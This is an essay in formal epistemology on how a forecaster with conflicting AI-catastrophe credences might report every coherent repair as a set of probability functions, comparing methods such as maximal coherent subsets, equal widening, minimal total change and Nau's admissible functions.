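# Reporting conflicting AI risk credences as a set of coherent alternatives

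## The case for reporting every coherent repair

People who study the risks of advanced AI often state a p(doom), which is their credence (degree of confidence from 0 to 1) that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. They usually hold other credences that bear on the same outcome, and together these are coherent only if one probability function can satisfy them all. For example, a forecaster might give a credence of 0.8 that AI will outperform people at nearly all intellectual work by 2100, 0.5 that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if such AI arrives, and, when asked directly, 0.1 that this catastrophe will happen. She also assumes that the catastrophe cannot happen without such AI. Her first two credences then imply a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which contradicts her direct estimate of 0.1, so she cannot coherently keep all three.

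Giving up any one of the numbers is enough. The two that remain fix the value of the third:

| Judgment she gives up | Advanced AI by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 if advanced AI arrives | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct estimate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The conditional estimate | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| The estimate for advanced AI | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Each row is a coherent completion, a full probability function that keeps her stated judgments as far as coherence allows. One proposal is that she should report every coherent set of credences that keeps as much as possible of what she judged. She would then give all three rows as her opinion, and her p(doom) for 2100 would run from 0.1 to 0.4. Most arguments for this come from philosophers who defend sets of probability functions in general and were mostly thinking of a different sort of person.

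### The argument from arbitrariness

The simplest argument is that the forecaster has nothing to choose with. Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, wrote that a person may decline to name a number out of a clear judgment that, on the available evidence, "making a numerically determinate judgment would be unwarranted and arbitrary". Levi was not discussing incoherent people, but his thought extends to the forecaster like this:

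1. Each of the three repairs keeps as much of what she judged as coherence allows.
2. She knows of no asymmetry, meaning a reason to revise one of the conflicting judgments before the others.
3. If she reports one repair alone, she tells her audience that she holds its numbers and not the rival numbers.
4. A report of someone's opinion should contain nothing arbitrary.
5. So she should not report one repair alone.
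6. A report of all the repairs favours none of them.
7. So, if she is going to report probabilities at all, she should report all the repairs.

Premise 3 can be defended on the ground that reporting only one repair misleads readers about what she believes. "My credence in catastrophe by 2100 is 0.4" is a claim about the speaker's own beliefs, and it is misleading at best if she is just as ready to say 0.1. This defence does not depend on any risk that she will pick the wrong repair. Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, holds that rival credal distributions are neither true nor false, so rejecting one of them risks no error, but Levi accepts that claims about what someone believes are true or false. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, does speak of a risk of error in ruling out a probability estimate, but leaves open what the error would be relative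 to.

Premise 4 is too strong as it stands. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) asks why someone who reports 80% for rain tomorrow should not report 79% or 81% instead, and then asks defenders of ranges a similar question. If a credence has no sharp boundaries, an interval with two exact ends misdescribes it too. The forecaster's range has this problem. It ends at 0.4 because she said 0.8 and 0.5, and she could hardly defend 0.8 over 0.79. She also had to decide what "as much as possible" means, and counting the judgments she keeps is only one answer. If a report must contain nothing arbitrary, she cannot report the range either.

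The argument can rest on a comparative premise, that people should not add an arbitrary choice they could have left out. If she had said 0.79, the top of her range would have moved from 0.4 to 0.395, whereas choosing one repair over another can change her p(doom) by a factor of four. Reporting the range therefore leaves some arbitrariness but avoids the choice that affects the answer most.

A forecaster who wants a single number could weight the repairs equally and report their average, 0.2, but that average depends on how she divided her reasoning into steps. Suppose she had split the conditional estimate of 0.5 into two steps, both necessary for catastrophe, with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.8. She could then drop any one of four judgments instead of three, and the average would fall to 0.175, although her view of the world had not changed. The range would still run from 0.1 to 0.4.

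Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, gives a more general version of the problem, using Bas van Fraassen's puzzle about a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. A side of at most 1 metre gets probability 1/2 if we treat the two halves of the range of side lengths alike, but 1/4 if we treat the four equal bands of face area alike. Bradley's principle is that if you have no reason to treat two claims differently, your attitudes to them should not differ. No single probability function can satisfy this principle in full generality, and Bradley argues that some sets of functions do better. The puzzle concerns ignorance rather than conflicting judgments, but it does count against the idea that equal weighting is automatically neutral.

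### Levi's suspense between opinions

Levi thought of sets of probability functions as a way to represent conflict. In *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and his book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), he replaced the single probability function of orthodox Bayesian theory with a credal set, a non-empty set of probability functions, any of which the person may use to calculate expected values. He also required the set to be convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member.

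His usual example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every permissible probability function assigns 1/3 to drawing a red ball. For drawing a black ball, the functions assign every value from 0 to 2/3, and the person suspends judgment among them.

An orthodox Bayesian can accept such a set and still deny that anyone is suspending judgment. On what Levi calls the black box reading, the person has one exact but hidden probability function, and the set lists the candidates for it. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage understood ranges this way. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld 2011) quotes their comparison with a triangle of which you know only the longest and shortest sides. You can bound its area, but you would not conclude that the area is indeterminate. Levi replies that the functions in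 a credal set are not guesses at anything, and that even a superhuman reasoner with perfect self-knowledge ought sometimes to have more than one.

Levi shows the difference with a tennis match. Miss Julie is in suspense between a credence of 0.9 and a credence of 0.1 that player 1 will win. If these were rival hypotheses, exactly one of them true, she could give the first a probability of x and the second 1 − x. Her credence in a win would then be 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), a single number that is neither 0.9 nor 0.1 unless x is 0 or 1, and she would no longer be in suspense. The forecaster would also end up with a single credence if she assigned probabilities to her repairs, so on Levi's view she should not treat them as things that might be true.

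Levi's reason for suspending judgment is to avoid begging the question. In *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry* (2012, first printed in 1985), Levi considers people who disagree and have good reason to investigate the matter together. An early step is to find what they already agree on and use that as the uncontroversial basis for the inquiry, because starting from one party's view would assume the point in dispute. His 1980 book has a related idea about a person torn between two probability functions. According to the *Historical appendix* to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities, Levi held that suspending judgment between the two functions should not rule out any potential resolution of the conflict, and he counted every weighted average of them as a potential resolution.

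Levi adds that disagreement alone is no reason to open your mind, since two people can simply tolerate each other's views. The forecaster cannot do that because she holds both views herself, which arguably makes the retreat to common ground more pressing for her than for two strangers. This goes beyond Levi's point, but it is a fairly natural extension.

Convexity is harder to carry over. An equal average of the first two rows of the table gives 0.8 to advanced AI, 0.3125 to catastrophe if it arrives and 0.25 to catastrophe overall. Each row keeps two of the forecaster's three judgments, but this average keeps only one. An equal average of all three rows gives 0.6, one third and 0.2, and keeps none. Levi would admit these averages as possible compromises, but someone who wants to report only the repairs that keep as many judgments as possible has to leave them out. The range for catastrophe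 overall is 0.1 to 0.4 with or without the averages, but including them changes what else the forecaster can be said to believe.

### Opinion as what the functions share

Richard Jeffrey, van Fraassen and Mark Kaplan arrived at sets of probability functions by asking how to represent a person whose judgments are too few to fix a single function. Kaplan starts from the difference between being indifferent and being undecided. Someone who is indifferent between two options has judged them equally good, so a slight improvement to one would lead her to prefer it. An undecided person has made no such judgment and may remain undecided after the improvement. Her preferences are incomplete, and each way of completing them yields a probability function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Kaplan holds that the set of all those functions represents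 what she believes. He thinks a person with a determinate probability for every hypothesis would often fail to give the evidence its due, so he does not regard using a set as a concession to human weakness.

Jeffrey also held that real preference rankings are fragmentary and that they determine infinite sets of probability functions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as willing to adopt a uniform distribution "as a precise characterization of my uncertainty", which Kaplan would consider unjustified precision. Jeffrey's view therefore supports allowing forecasters to report a set but gives little support to requiring it.

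Rain seems more likely than not to van Fraassen, but he doubts that there is an answer to whether it is more than π times as likely as not. He therefore represents a person's opinion by a class of probability functions and, in a passage that Lyon quotes, takes the person's degrees of belief to be "what the members of that class have in common". This is the supervaluationist reading, named after a theory of vague language on which "he is bald" is true if it is true on every admissible way of drawing the line between bald and not bald. Applied to credences, this means that a claim belongs to a person's opinion only if every function in the class agrees on it.

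If the forecaster reports the three rows of the table and applies this rule, she still asserts quite a lot:

- Catastrophe by 2100 has a probability of at least 0.1 and at most 0.4, so it is less likely than not.
- If advanced AI arrives by 2100, the probability of catastrophe by then is at least 0.125 and at most 0.5.
- Learning that advanced AI will arrive would raise the probability of catastrophe.
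- Advanced AI by 2100 has a probability of at least 0.2, and its arrival is more likely than catastrophe.
- Exactly one of her three original judgments has to go.

She also keeps any judgment that plays no part in the conflict, such as a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. She loses all three of the numbers she began with, because each of them changes in one row. She can no longer even say that advanced AI is more likely than not to arrive by 2100, which she had put at 0.8. Every row makes her p(doom) either 0.1 or 0.4, so she asserts that it is one or the other without asserting either value, an oddity familiar from supervaluationism about vague words.

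On Levi's convex set both the either/or and the last item on the list disappear, since the averages have intermediate values and break two or three of her judgments at once. I think it is fair to count this against convexity here. → no

[Correction: delete the two fragments just above, from "I think it is fair" to "no"; they are a drafting slip. The section continues here.]

Three separate ranges would also give less information than the set. The ranges above include a probability of 0.2 for advanced AI and 0.125 for catastrophe if it arrives, but no row combines these values, which together would imply a p(doom) of 0.025. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler make the general point that upper and lower probabilities omit some of the information in a set of probability functions.

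### From gaps to conflicts

All of this suits a person whose judgments are incomplete. If the forecaster had given 0.8 for advanced AI and said nothing else, catastrophe by 2100 could have any probability from 0 to 0.8, and the set of compatible functions would describe her well. De Finetti proved, and Vicig and Seidenfeld restate, that when someone's probabilities are coherent, the values she could coherently give to a further event form a non-empty closed interval.

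Because the forecaster's judgments are incoherent, no function is compatible with all of them. The set that Kaplan or van Fraassen would assign to her is therefore empty, and every claim is trivially true of all the members of an empty set. Similarly, no triangle has sides of 1, 1 and 3 metres, so someone who reports those lengths has got at least one measurement wrong rather than left the area open.

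One way to extend these views to conflicting credences is in two steps. First, the forecaster finds the conflict, which gives her a reason to withdraw something. What she has left is then coherent but incomplete, so the views of Jeffrey, van Fraassen and Kaplan apply to it unchanged. She still has to decide how much to withdraw. If she withdraws all three numbers, what remains is also coherent, but her p(doom) for 2100 runs from 0 to 1. To get the narrower range, she needs a conservation principle that she should give up no more than the conflict forces her to. The conflict forces her to give up one judgment but doesn't determine which, so she keeps whatever holds no matter which one she gives up. This argument goes beyond the existing literature and depends mainly on the conservation principle.

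Elkin and Wheeler's work on peer disagreement offers the principle some support. They consider people who have the same evidence, expertise and reasoning ability but different credences. They argue that if one person's credence in rain is 0.8 and another's is 0.9, neither should move to 0.5, because both think rain is much more likely than not and disagreeing about the exact number is no reason to give that up. By the same reasoning, the forecaster should keep the upper limit of 0.4, since all her repairs agree on it.

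Peers should keep a set of their probability functions instead of averaging them, because averaging can destroy a shared judgment that two events are independent. For example, one meteorologist gives rain a probability of 0.40 and heads on a biased coin 0.2, while another gives them 0.55 and 0.6. Both regard the coin as irrelevant to the weather. Averaging their functions gives rain together with heads a probability of 0.205, but the averaged probabilities of rain and of heads multiply to 0.19. The averaged function therefore treats the coin as evidence about the weather, which neither meteorologist believes. A set containing only their two functions preserves their agreement that the coin is irrelevant.

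Elkin and Wheeler start with peers who are each coherent, so their argument would apply directly if the three repairs were three forecasters. They mention that one could start with peers whose credences are already indeterminate, but indeterminate credences are not the same as incoherent ones. Their argument applies once there are several coherent candidates on a par, and it does not explain how one incoherent person comes to have them.

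Another difference is that each meteorologist actually holds the credences in question, whereas nobody holds the third repair. The forecaster never thought that advanced AI had a 0.2 chance of arriving by 2100; she gets that figure by dividing 0.1 by 0.5. She also cannot choose between the repairs by counting how many agree. Elkin and Wheeler allow that a lone dissenter may reasonably give way to nine peers who agree, but the two repairs that put catastrophe at 0.1 reflect a single judgment, because both retain the same direct estimate.

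The forecaster's evidence may not justify the set she reports, because that set comes from three numbers she happened to state, and her evidence might support a wider range or a different one. Elkin finds no compelling epistemic justification for credal sets in Levi's early work, and follows James Joyce in looking for one in the character of the evidence. If a machine makes coins of any bias and you know nothing about the proportions, the least risky course is to adopt every probability function consistent with what you know. That may be right, but it only justifies a set fixed by the evidence.

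Bowen (2021) discusses a case somewhat closer to the forecaster's. Bowen defends suspended judgment, represented by imprecise credences, in the Probabilistic Liar, where a person's own credence can act as evidence for the claim it concerns. The difficulty comes from self-reference rather than a shortage of evidence, but it still involves a peculiar proposition, and the forecaster's propositions are ordinary.

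The unowned numbers may be the easier problem, since she can check whether she could accept the figure that each row implies. Suppose she cannot take 0.2 for advanced AI seriously, given what she knows about the field. She has then found an asymmetry between the rows and can drop the third. Her p(doom) for 2100 still ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, but both remaining rows give advanced AI a probability of 0.8, so she can assert that number again.

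## How to build the set when no coherent credences fit every judgment

The forecaster found her three repairs by crossing out one number at a time. With thirty judgments instead of three, she would need a general method. The standard methods fail when judgments conflict, because they assume the judgments are coherent.

### What coherent judgments imply

De Finetti's result that coherent judgments confine any further probability to a closed interval, which he later called the fundamental theorem of probability, also shows how to find the interval. List every outcome that logic allows for the events in question, and give each outcome an unknown probability w. If the person has assigned probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to events E₁, …, Eₙ, the lowest coherent probability for a new event E is the solution to this problem:

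- minimise the sum of the w's for the outcomes in which E happens,
- while every w is at least 0 and all of them add up to 1,
- and, for each judged event Eᵢ, the w's for the outcomes in which it happens add up to pᵢ.

Maximising the same sum gives the highest coherent probability. Both problems are linear programs, which ordinary software can solve. Lad, Dickey and Rahman (1990) put the theorem in this form in *The fundamental theorem of prevision* and extended it to people who state bounds rather than exact probabilities.

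Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.3 that people will use AI to cause a major disaster by 2100, and 0.2 that an AI accident will cause one. Both could happen, with a probability w that she has not given. Misuse alone then has a probability of 0.3 − w, an accident alone 0.2 − w, and neither 0.5 + w. None of these can be negative, so w lies between 0 and 0.2. The probability of at least one disaster is 0.5 − w, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5. In general, the probability that at least one of two events happens is at least the larger of their probabilities and at most their sum. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig derive this rule in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, using the methods of George Boole, who posed the problem in 1854.

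Peter Walley's natural extension gives the same bounds using bets. It treats each credence as the price at which the person would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A ticket on at least one disaster pays whenever a misuse ticket does, so it is worth at least 0.3 to her. It never pays more than a misuse ticket and an accident ticket together, which cost 0.5, so it is worth no more than that.

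To state this in general, let E stand for 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The lower probability of E is the highest price μ for which some stakes λ₁, …, λₙ satisfy

E − μ ≥ λ₁(E₁ − p₁) + … + λₙ(Eₙ − pₙ)

in every possible outcome. The right-hand side is her gain from a combination of bets that she already accepts, with negative stakes for the tickets she sells. Buying E at μ therefore never leaves her worse off than those bets would. The upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability that E does not happen.

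Walley and colleagues prove that natural extension gives exactly de Finetti's interval when the judgments are exact and coherent. Natural extension also works when people start from ranges or conditional probabilities. Even a long list of judgments can leave a fairly wide interval. In one of their examples, a person assigns an exact probability to each of the 27 possible sets of results in a three-match football tournament. The probability that team X wins the tournament still runs from 0.325 to 0.53, because some results leave teams level on points and she has not said how the ties would break.

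### Why conflicting judgments leave an empty set

The forecaster's judgments allow three outcomes: catastrophe, advanced AI without catastrophe, and no advanced AI. If a is the probability of advanced AI by 2100 and d is the probability of catastrophe by then, her judgments become the constraints a = 0.8, d = 0.5a and d = 0.1. These conflict, so the linear program has no solution.

Natural extension fails for a different reason. The forecaster would accept all of these bets:

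- She buys, for 0.5, a ticket that pays 1 if catastrophe happens and refunds her if advanced AI never arrives.
- She buys, for 0.4, half a ticket on advanced AI.
- She sells, for 0.1, a ticket on catastrophe.

She loses 0.3 overall in every case. If catastrophe happens, she gains 0.5 and 0.1 on the tickets she bought and loses 0.9 on the one she sold. If advanced AI arrives without catastrophe, she loses 0.5 on one ticket and gains 0.1 on each of the other two. If advanced AI never arrives, she gets her refund on one ticket, loses 0.4 on the other one she bought, and gains 0.1 on the one she sold.

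Anyone could repeat these bets until her losses were as large as they liked. Buying a ticket at any price is then better for her than some combination of bets she already accepts, so the definition sets no upper limit on μ, and the lower probability of every event is infinite.

Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009), in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*, distinguish the case where no probability function fits a person's stated ranges from a milder fault, where at least one function fits but none that fits reaches one of the end points. Natural extension corrects the milder fault by tightening the ranges. When no function fits, they write of the assessment that "there is no unique way to adjust it".

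A drawing makes the options easier to compare. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, represents each probability function as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for three outcomes. Each judgment is a straight line across the triangle, made up of the functions that satisfy it. If the judgments are coherent, the lines share a point. One of Nau's examples has the same form as the forecaster's judgments. It has a probability for one event, a conditional probability for a second event given the first, and a probability for both that does not equal the product of the other two. The three lines cross in pairs and enclose a small triangle, whose corners in the forecaster's case are her three repairs.

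### Dropping judgments

The simplest way to generalise the crossing-out is to find every maximal coherent subset, a group of judgments that is coherent but becomes incoherent if any other stated judgment is added. In *Combining imprecise probability masses with maximal coherent subsets*, Destercke and Antoine apply this idea to sources of information that contradict each other. They credit it to a 1970 paper by Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor. The ordinary methods work again within each subset. The results can then be combined in a union, which keeps them all, or in an average that gives larger subsets more weight.

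The forecaster's three maximal coherent subsets yield her three repairs, so their union contains only two credences for catastrophe by 2100, 0.1 and 0.4. The subsets are the same size, so they get equal weight and the weighted average is 0.2. This is the figure that changes when she divides her reasoning into more steps.

Destercke and Antoine warn that unions can quickly become uninformative. They tested unions and weighted averages on groups of decision trees, simple classification programs whose outputs often conflict. With ten trees sorting satellite images, a union over the five largest subsets included the right class 98% of the time, but it often named several classes. On a measure that penalizes naming more than one, the union scored 0.64 and the weighted average 0.87.

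A more basic problem is that a tiny conflict can produce a wide range. Suppose the person with credences of 0.3 in misuse and 0.2 in an accident also gives 0.51 to at least one of the two, which is 0.01 above the highest coherent value. If she drops the 0.51, the probability of at least one disaster can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. If she drops one of the other judgments instead, it stays at 0.51. The union therefore contains every value from 0.3 to 0.5, plus 0.51. If she had said 0.50, her judgments would have been coherent and the answer would have been exactly 0.50.

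The method treats a dropped judgment as if she had never made it, although 0.51 is good evidence that she thinks the true figure is nearer 0.5 than 0.3. She could fix this by keeping, for each subset, only the functions closest to the judgment she dropped. That would narrow the range to 0.50 to 0.51, but it requires a way to measure closeness. The problem does not appear in the forecaster's own case, because any two of her judgments already determine the third.

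### Widening every judgment

The forecaster could turn each conflicting number into a range instead of dropping any. Walley and colleagues suggest loosening every judgment in the conflict by the same amount ε, using the smallest ε that coherence permits. Judgments outside the conflict, such as her 0.5 for a fair coin, can stay as they are.

Her judgments clash because the implied estimate of 0.4 is higher than the direct estimate of 0.1. The ranges first become compatible when the lowest values for advanced AI and for catastrophe given advanced AI multiply to the highest value for catastrophe:

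(0.8 − ε)(0.5 − ε) = 0.1 + ε

The solution is ε ≈ 0.139, where only one function satisfies all three ranges. It assigns a probability of about 0.66 to advanced AI, 0.36 to catastrophe if advanced AI arrives, and 0.24 to catastrophe overall.

This keeps none of her numbers and produces no range. To get a set, she has to widen further than coherence requires:

| Widening of each judgment | Catastrophe by 2100 |
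|---|---|
| 0.139 | 0.24 |
| 0.15 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.50 |

The row for 0.30 matches the range from her three repairs only by coincidence. The method gives her no way to choose which row to report.

The extra widening also admits functions that she has no reason to consider. At a widening of 0.20, one such function assigns a probability of 1 to advanced AI and 0.3 to catastrophe. Raising the estimate for advanced AI above 0.8 makes the conflict worse, and this function is coherent only because its conditional estimate is low enough to compensate.

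Walley and colleagues find it slightly more natural to loosen judgments in proportion to their size. They treat each exact probability as two lower bounds, one on the event happening and one on it not happening, and shrink both by the same fraction. For the forecaster, the smallest fraction that works is about 18%, which gives a single function in which catastrophe has probability 0.27. The smallest equal widening also depends on how she divides her reasoning. If she splits her conditional estimate of 0.5 into steps of 0.625 and 0.8, as before, the result falls from 0.239 to 0.226.

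People who state ranges from the start can get a range back without choosing how far to widen. In an example from Capotorti and colleagues, someone gives an event a probability of 0.1 to 0.3 in one situation, 0.2 to 0.4 in another, and 0.6 to 0.8 given that at least one of the two situations holds. But the first two ranges limit the last probability to at most 0.523. The method fixes each of the six end points in turn, finds the nearest coherent probabilities, and reports the lowest and highest resulting values. The last range becomes 0.49 to 0.65. The forecaster gave exact numbers, so her end points coincide and she would get back a single figure, about 0.21.

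### Making the smallest total change

Another option is to keep every correction that minimises the total change to the stated numbers. In *Efficient L1-based probability assessments correction* (SIPTA, *Proceedings of the 9th International Symposium on Imprecise Probability*, 2015), Baioletti and Capotorti minimise the sum of the absolute changes to all the judgments. Several corrections can tie for the smallest sum, which Baioletti and Capotorti treat as a reason to use a set of probability functions.

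Their example concerns doping in sport. An analyst assigns a probability of 0.9 to an athlete using banned drugs, 0.8 to a recent improvement in performance and 0.9 to a change in the athlete's biological profile. Doping always causes both signs, and the data cover only athletes who show at least one of them. For coherence, the probabilities of the two signs must therefore add up to at least 1 plus the probability of doping, which is 1.9, but the analyst's add up to only 1.7.

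The analyst has to close a gap of 0.2, and can do so by lowering the figure for doping, raising either of the others, or combining these changes. The best corrections form a four-sided region with these corners:

| Doping | Improved performance | Changed profile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Every point in the region has the same total change of 0.2. The probability of doping therefore runs from 0.7 to 0.9.

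The same thing can happen with p(doom). Suppose a forecaster gives 0.05 to AI causing human extinction by 2100, 0.10 to AI permanently disempowering humanity by then without extinction, and 0.10 to one or the other. The two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities should add up to the third number, but they add up to 0.15. She can lower either of the first two, raise the third, or split the change among them, and in every case the changes add up to 0.05. Her probability for one or the other may therefore lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.15.

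The same rule gives a single answer for the forecaster. Raising her direct estimate to 0.4 changes her numbers by a total of 0.3. Lowering the conditional estimate to 0.125 would change them by 0.375, and lowering the estimate for advanced AI to 0.2 would change them by 0.6. No combination of changes has a smaller total than 0.3, so the rule leaves only the repair that gives up the direct estimate.

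This result does not depend on how reliable the direct estimate is. Lowering her conditional estimate by 0.01 closes the gap by only 0.008, because she multiplies it by 0.8, and lowering her estimate for advanced AI by 0.01 closes it by only 0.005. Moving the direct estimate by 0.01 closes it by the full 0.01. No factor in a chain of probabilities is larger than 1, so changing one estimate in the chain never closes the gap by more than an equal change to the direct estimate would. If she has no view about which judgment is wrong, a rule that always changes the direct estimate does not represent her opinion.

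The 2015 method covers only unconditional judgments, so applying it to the forecaster's conditional estimate is an extension of it. Baioletti and Capotorti (2022) extend the method to conditional judgments in *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets*, and how one measures an error in such a judgment matters a great deal.

Potyka and Thimm, in *Probabilistic Reasoning with Inconsistent Beliefs Using Inconsistency Measures*, a paper for the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI (2015), also keep all the functions that violate the judgments least. But they measure the error in a conditional judgment by how far its equation is from holding. For the forecaster's conditional estimate the error is |d − 0.5a|, not the change in the estimate itself. The total violation is then

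|a − 0.8| + |d − 0.5a| + |d − 0.1|

The smallest total is still 0.3, but with a at 0.8, any value of d from 0.1 to 0.4 now achieves it. A technical decision about conditional errors has therefore widened p(doom) from exactly 0.4 to that whole range.

Potyka and Thimm let the user choose how to combine the violations. Minimising the sum of their squares gives the forecaster a probability of catastrophe of 0.233, and minimising the largest violation gives 0.22. Only minimising the plain sum gives a range. Potyka and Thimm show the same pattern with two experts who assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 to a share price rising. The plain sum allows any probability from 0.1 to 0.8, while the other two rules give 0.45.

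They also set out conditions that any method of this kind should meet, and prove that their own method meets them. It should agree with the ordinary bounds when the judgments are coherent. It should respect facts that the user has declared fixed, such as the forecaster's assumption that catastrophe requires advanced AI. Judgments about one topic should not affect conclusions about an unrelated one. They also want slightly incoherent judgments to give nearly the same answer as similar coherent ones, and they prove a weaker form of this. In the example of the two disasters, where dropping judgments gave a range from 0.3 to 0.51, their plain sum gives 0.50 to 0.51.

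### Keeping every function that no other beats

Minimising total error requires choosing how much error in one judgment is worth how much error in another. Nau describes a set that doesn't require this choice. It contains the admissible probability functions, where a function is admissible if no other is at least as close to every judgment and closer to at least one.

For the forecaster, the admissible functions are exactly those in the triangle whose corners are her three repairs. They assign a probability of at most 0.8 to advanced AI, at most 0.5 to catastrophe if it arrives, and at least 0.1 to catastrophe overall. No move from a point inside the triangle gets closer to all three judgments, because that would require raising the first two probabilities while lowering the third, which is their product. From any point outside, some move toward the triangle gets closer to at least one judgment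 without getting further from another. Within the triangle, her probability of catastrophe runs from 0.1 to 0.4.

Unlike the result of the total-change rule, this set does not depend on how she measures the error in the conditional estimate. The same functions are admissible whether she uses the change in the estimate or Potyka and Thimm's equation, because admissibility depends only on which of two functions is closer on each judgment, not on how much closer it is. The set also gives a narrow range when the conflict is small. In the two-disaster case with 0.51, the admissible functions give 0.50 to 0.51.

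The triangle contains every correction reached so far for the forecaster's three judgments, from 0.21 to 0.4. This is because, if a rule penalises larger errors in each judgment more heavily, no other function can beat the one with the smallest penalty. Someone who accepts such a rule but cannot say how to weigh the judgments has good reason to keep the whole triangle.

Nau's paper uses linear programming to choose one admissible function and does not propose reporting the whole region. Each judgment is weighted by the person's confidence in it, and with equal weights the forecaster would get 0.22. Nau imagines her adjusting the weights and exploring the coherent alternatives until she is satisfied, and notes that suitable weights can reach any admissible point. Reporting the whole region is a natural next step for someone who has no reason to prefer one set of weights, but it describes the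 person's unsettled judgments instead of helping her settle them, as Nau intended.

### Whether to fill the gap between 0.1 and 0.4

Dropping judgments leaves two possible credences for catastrophe, while the admissible region includes every value between them. The equal average of the first two repairs keeps at most one of her three judgments, as does any function that gives catastrophe a credence of 0.25, whereas each repair keeps two.

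By that count, 0.25 does not belong in the set. Baioletti and Capotorti give some support to this view when they discuss combining different people's opinions. They say that Walley's usual approach, which they call a "least commitment" procedure, is to include every average of the conflicting opinions. They prefer to avoid, as far as possible, values that appear in neither opinion, but they do not reject all intermediate values. Their doping example allows a probability of 0.8, halfway between 0.7 and 0.9, because it needs no more total change than either of those values does.

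Potyka and Thimm's sets always include the averages of their members. For the forecaster, 0.25 has the same total violation as 0.1 or 0.4, because moving to 0.25 from either value increases the error in one judgment by as much as it reduces the error in another. Destercke and Antoine include the values in between more simply. When they take a union, they record only the lowest and highest probability for each outcome and allow any probability between them.

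The disagreement depends on what the forecaster means by her numbers. If she means exactly 0.5, perhaps because she is describing a coin toss, then a function that gives 0.49 contradicts her judgment just as one that gives 0.1 does. In that case, it makes sense to count how many judgments each function keeps, and the gap should stay empty. But hardly anyone intends that precision about a catastrophe that has never happened. If her numbers are approximate, a function that misses two of them by a moderate amount may represent her better than one that keeps two and cuts the third from 0.8 to 0.2. Treating the numbers as approximate seems more realistic for estimates of AI risk, and it favours filling the gap.

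Filling it has the drawbacks already described for Levi's averages, and the forecaster has to average the full probability functions rather than each number separately. The repair that gives up the conditional estimate assigns 0.8 to advanced AI, 0.125 to catastrophe if advanced AI arrives, and 0.1 to catastrophe. The repair that gives up the estimate for advanced AI assigns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Averaging each number separately gives 0.5, 0.3125 and 0.1, which are incoherent because 0.5 × 0.3125 is about 0.156, more than the 0.1 assigned to catastrophe. Capotorti and colleagues point out the same feature in their own example, where the coherent combinations of conditional probabilities form a curved region that does not contain all averages of its points. Averaging the full probability functions gives 0.5 to advanced AI, 0.2 to catastrophe if advanced AI arrives, and 0.1 to catastrophe.

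The lower and upper probabilities of catastrophe are the same whether or not the set includes the values between them, so a forecaster who reports only those two numbers doesn't have to decide whether to include the values in between. If she says that her credence is "anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4", she has included them.

### Whether the arbitrary choice has come back

The argument for reporting every repair was that the forecaster had no reason to choose one. But what counts as a repair depends on the method:

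| Method | Advanced AI by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop judgments, keep every result | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.1 or 0.4 |
| Drop judgments, average the results | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Least equal widening | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Equal widening of 0.2 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Smallest total change in the numbers | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Smallest total violation (Potyka and Thimm) | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Smallest largest violation (Potyka and Thimm) | 0.68 | 0.22 |
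| Admissible functions (Nau) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

A critic could fairly say that she has only replaced an arbitrary choice of number with an arbitrary choice of method. The method can determine whether her p(doom) is 0.4 or a range that goes down to 0.1, so calling the result "every coherent repair" would hide that choice from her readers.

Choosing a method is easier to defend than choosing a repair, however, because methods can be compared by their assumptions. The smallest-total-change rule assumes that moving any judgment by 0.01 is as bad as moving any other by 0.01. With a chain of conditional estimates, this always favors changing the direct estimate instead. Equal widening makes a similar assumption and also needs an extra number from the forecaster to produce a range. Admissibility assumes only that being closer to a judgment is better. By the comparative premise, people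 should not add an arbitrary choice they could have left out, which makes admissibility the most defensible method here.

If she is unsure which rule for minimising error is right, she can apply all of them and keep every answer. These answers all lie in the admissible region, so the range for catastrophe would be no wider than 0.1 to 0.4. This limit holds here even if choosing a method requires a further method, and so on without end.

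Another reason to prefer the admissible region is that it stays the same when a judgment appears twice. If the forecaster repeats her direct estimate of 0.1 and an analyst mistakenly enters it as two judgments, minimizing total violation gives only 0.1 instead of the range from 0.1 to 0.4. Potyka and Thimm report the same effect in their share-price example, where adding a third expert who says 0.7 reduces the range from 0.1–0.8 to the median, 0.7. That may be sensible if the third expert has separate evidence, but repeating a judgment adds no evidence.

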